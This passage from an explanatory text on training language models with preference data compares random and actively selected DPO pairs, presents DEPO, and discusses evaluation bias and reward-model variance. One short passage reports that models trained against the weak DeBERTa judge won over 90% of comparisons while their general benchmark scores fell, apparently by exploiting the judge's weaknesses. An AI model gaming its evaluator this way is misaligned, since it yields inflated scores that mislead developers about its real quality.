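Selecting pairs with large predicted differences doesn't always help. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested this approach in online DPO:

1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The method keeps the prompts with the least predictable responses.
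3. From these, it takes the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's own score for a response.
4. A judge labels the pairs, and the model trains on them.

The random version drew pairs uniformly from the same kind of candidates and used the same number of labels. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters, and prompts from the Anthropic and UltraFeedback datasets. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to GPT-5.

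Selecting queries gave no consistent advantage over choosing them at random. With Qwen3-1.7B, selection was never significantly better, and with GPT-5-mini as the judge it was worse. Each round also took about 20 times as long, which matters a lot when a model supplies the labels in seconds but much less when people have to read every pair.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses are already informative enough, and that its pretraining leaves little for selection to improve. The source of the responses may also explain why the quality-gap rules did so much better in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Its candidates came from 30 models of very different sizes, so large quality gaps were easy to find. Responses from a single model are usually closer in quality.

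When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless, selecting the pairs helped it keep its accuracy on general benchmarks. Some runs with random pairs collapsed, and average accuracy fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. The drop varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of about 16 and 14 points. With selected pairs, accuracy changed by less than half a point. This benefit was much smaller with the stronger models, and selection did not meaningfully raise Gemma-2B's win rate.

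The same experiments show why a high win rate can be misleading. With DeBERTa as the judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons, but their scores on general benchmarks fell by over 10 points. They had probably learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

A developer can also leave the choice of pairs to chance and change the training instead. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method called DEPO that works as follows:

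1. The current model writes two responses, and a reward model labels them.
2. The method represents the pair by the difference between the model's internal features for the two responses, and records which kinds of difference the data already cover.
3. Training combines the usual DPO loss with a bonus, which is larger for kinds of difference that the data cover poorly.

The bonus is meant to stop the model from abandoning types of response before it has enough evidence about them. The passive baseline was ordinary online DPO, which relies on the randomness of the model's own responses. Both methods started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts.

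| Test | Online DPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, prompts like those in training | 72.5% | 74.1% |
| Win rate, general prompts | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 41.6 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 63.1 | 63.2 |
| GSM8k, school mathematics | 77.4 | 78.4 |

The reported margins of error are 0.4 to 0.7 points, so the MMLU scores are effectively equal. The reward model that labelled the training pairs also determined the two win rates. A separate experiment on programming problems avoided this by running each program and preferring the one that passed more tests. DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems, 18.8% of the medium ones and 9.7% of the hard ones, compared with 57.6%, 14.5% and 8.7% for online DPO. Both methods trained for the same number of rounds, so these results show that DEPO performed better with a similar amount of feedback, but they do not measure how many fewer labels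 DEPO might need.

### What selected pairs cannot measure

Once a rule has chosen the pairs, the labelled pairs no longer represent all pairs. Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of clear pairs and 55% of close ones, and each kind makes up half of all pairs. Its accuracy over all pairs is 75%, but its measured accuracy will be 59% if nine in ten of the labelled pairs are close, and 91% if nine in ten are clear.

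Inverse weighting usually can't correct this. In the DeepMind system, once the model has written its 16 responses, the selected pair has probability 1 and the other 119 have probability 0. APO, InfoMax, DeltaUCB and the greedy method of Zhao and Jun also choose deterministically, except when breaking ties. DRTS chooses randomly, so its developers could estimate each pair's probability by repeating the draw many times, but they would have to do this before the next update changed the ensemble.

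Selection can also change which response a fitted model ranks first, as in the three-option example with cyclic preferences. The simulated experiments are poorly suited to detecting this problem because the preferences in them can't form a cycle, though human preferences might. Asghari and colleagues' labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* scores each response separately.

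Selecting pairs based on earlier labels also complicates confidence intervals. Zhao and Jun's second algorithm selects pairs this way in rounds, but their formula for the final interval requires that the selection not depend on the labels used to fit the model. After the last round, the algorithm collects new labels for the entire list of selected pairs and fits the final model to these alone. This makes the interval valid if the assumed model is correct, but the selected pairs still don't represent all pairs.

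Developers can measure average accuracy without these problems by setting aside a random sample of pairs. They need to draw prompts at random from those the system will receive, and sample two responses to each from the model they want to improve. They must not use these pairs for training or for choosing settings. With 1,000 such pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. If two reward models rank a tenth of the pairs differently, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1 percentage point.

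A thousand labels would add 5% to a budget of 20,000, which is small compared with a tenfold reduction. The experiments themselves rely on data that the selection rules did not choose. Zhao and Jun held out a random part of the Anthropic dataset, and Asghari and colleagues kept 1,000 prompts for the final evaluation.

The labels in the random sample can also be used for training. If the system records its prediction for a random pair before it receives the label, that prediction is a fair test of the current reward model. The pair can then be added to the training data, but it can no longer be used to test later versions.

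Like any random sample, this one is likely to miss rare failures. In Das and colleagues' example, one of 10,000 prompts differs from the rest, and a random test set of 1,000 has only a 10% chance of including it.

### Accuracy is not enough

Even an unbiased measure of accuracy doesn't determine how well a reward model will train a policy. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, whereas RLHF also uses the size of the difference. A reward model can rank every response correctly but give nearly the same reward to all the responses the language model is likely to write, which leaves very little signal for training.

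In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound is of order v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the predicted reward across the language model's own responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If v is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times larger. They also prove, in a simplified model of training, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every ranking wrong but gives a very high reward to one good response.

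In their main experiment, they used an existing reward model in place of human judgement. They fitted five reward models to data with different proportions of the language model's own responses, and used these reward models to train Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, with all rewards on a common scale.

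| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted only to the model's own responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted to half of each | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted only to UltraFeedback responses | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True rewards, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, and including the squeezed one helps make the correlations with accuracy negative.

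Accuracy still matters because an inaccurate reward model can cause the true reward to stop rising or even fall if training continues for long enough. Accuracy is also sufficient for some uses, such as only picking the best of several finished responses, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

The source of the test pairs also matters. In the last two columns of the table, the model fitted only to the language model's own responses is the most accurate of the five on those responses and the least accurate on UltraFeedback's. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the language model's own responses tended to work poorly for training the language model.

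Developers can use the same random pairs to estimate the variance without labels. For two independent responses to the same prompt, half the squared difference between their predicted rewards is an unbiased estimate of the variance for that prompt. Pairs selected for a large predicted difference would make the estimate too high.
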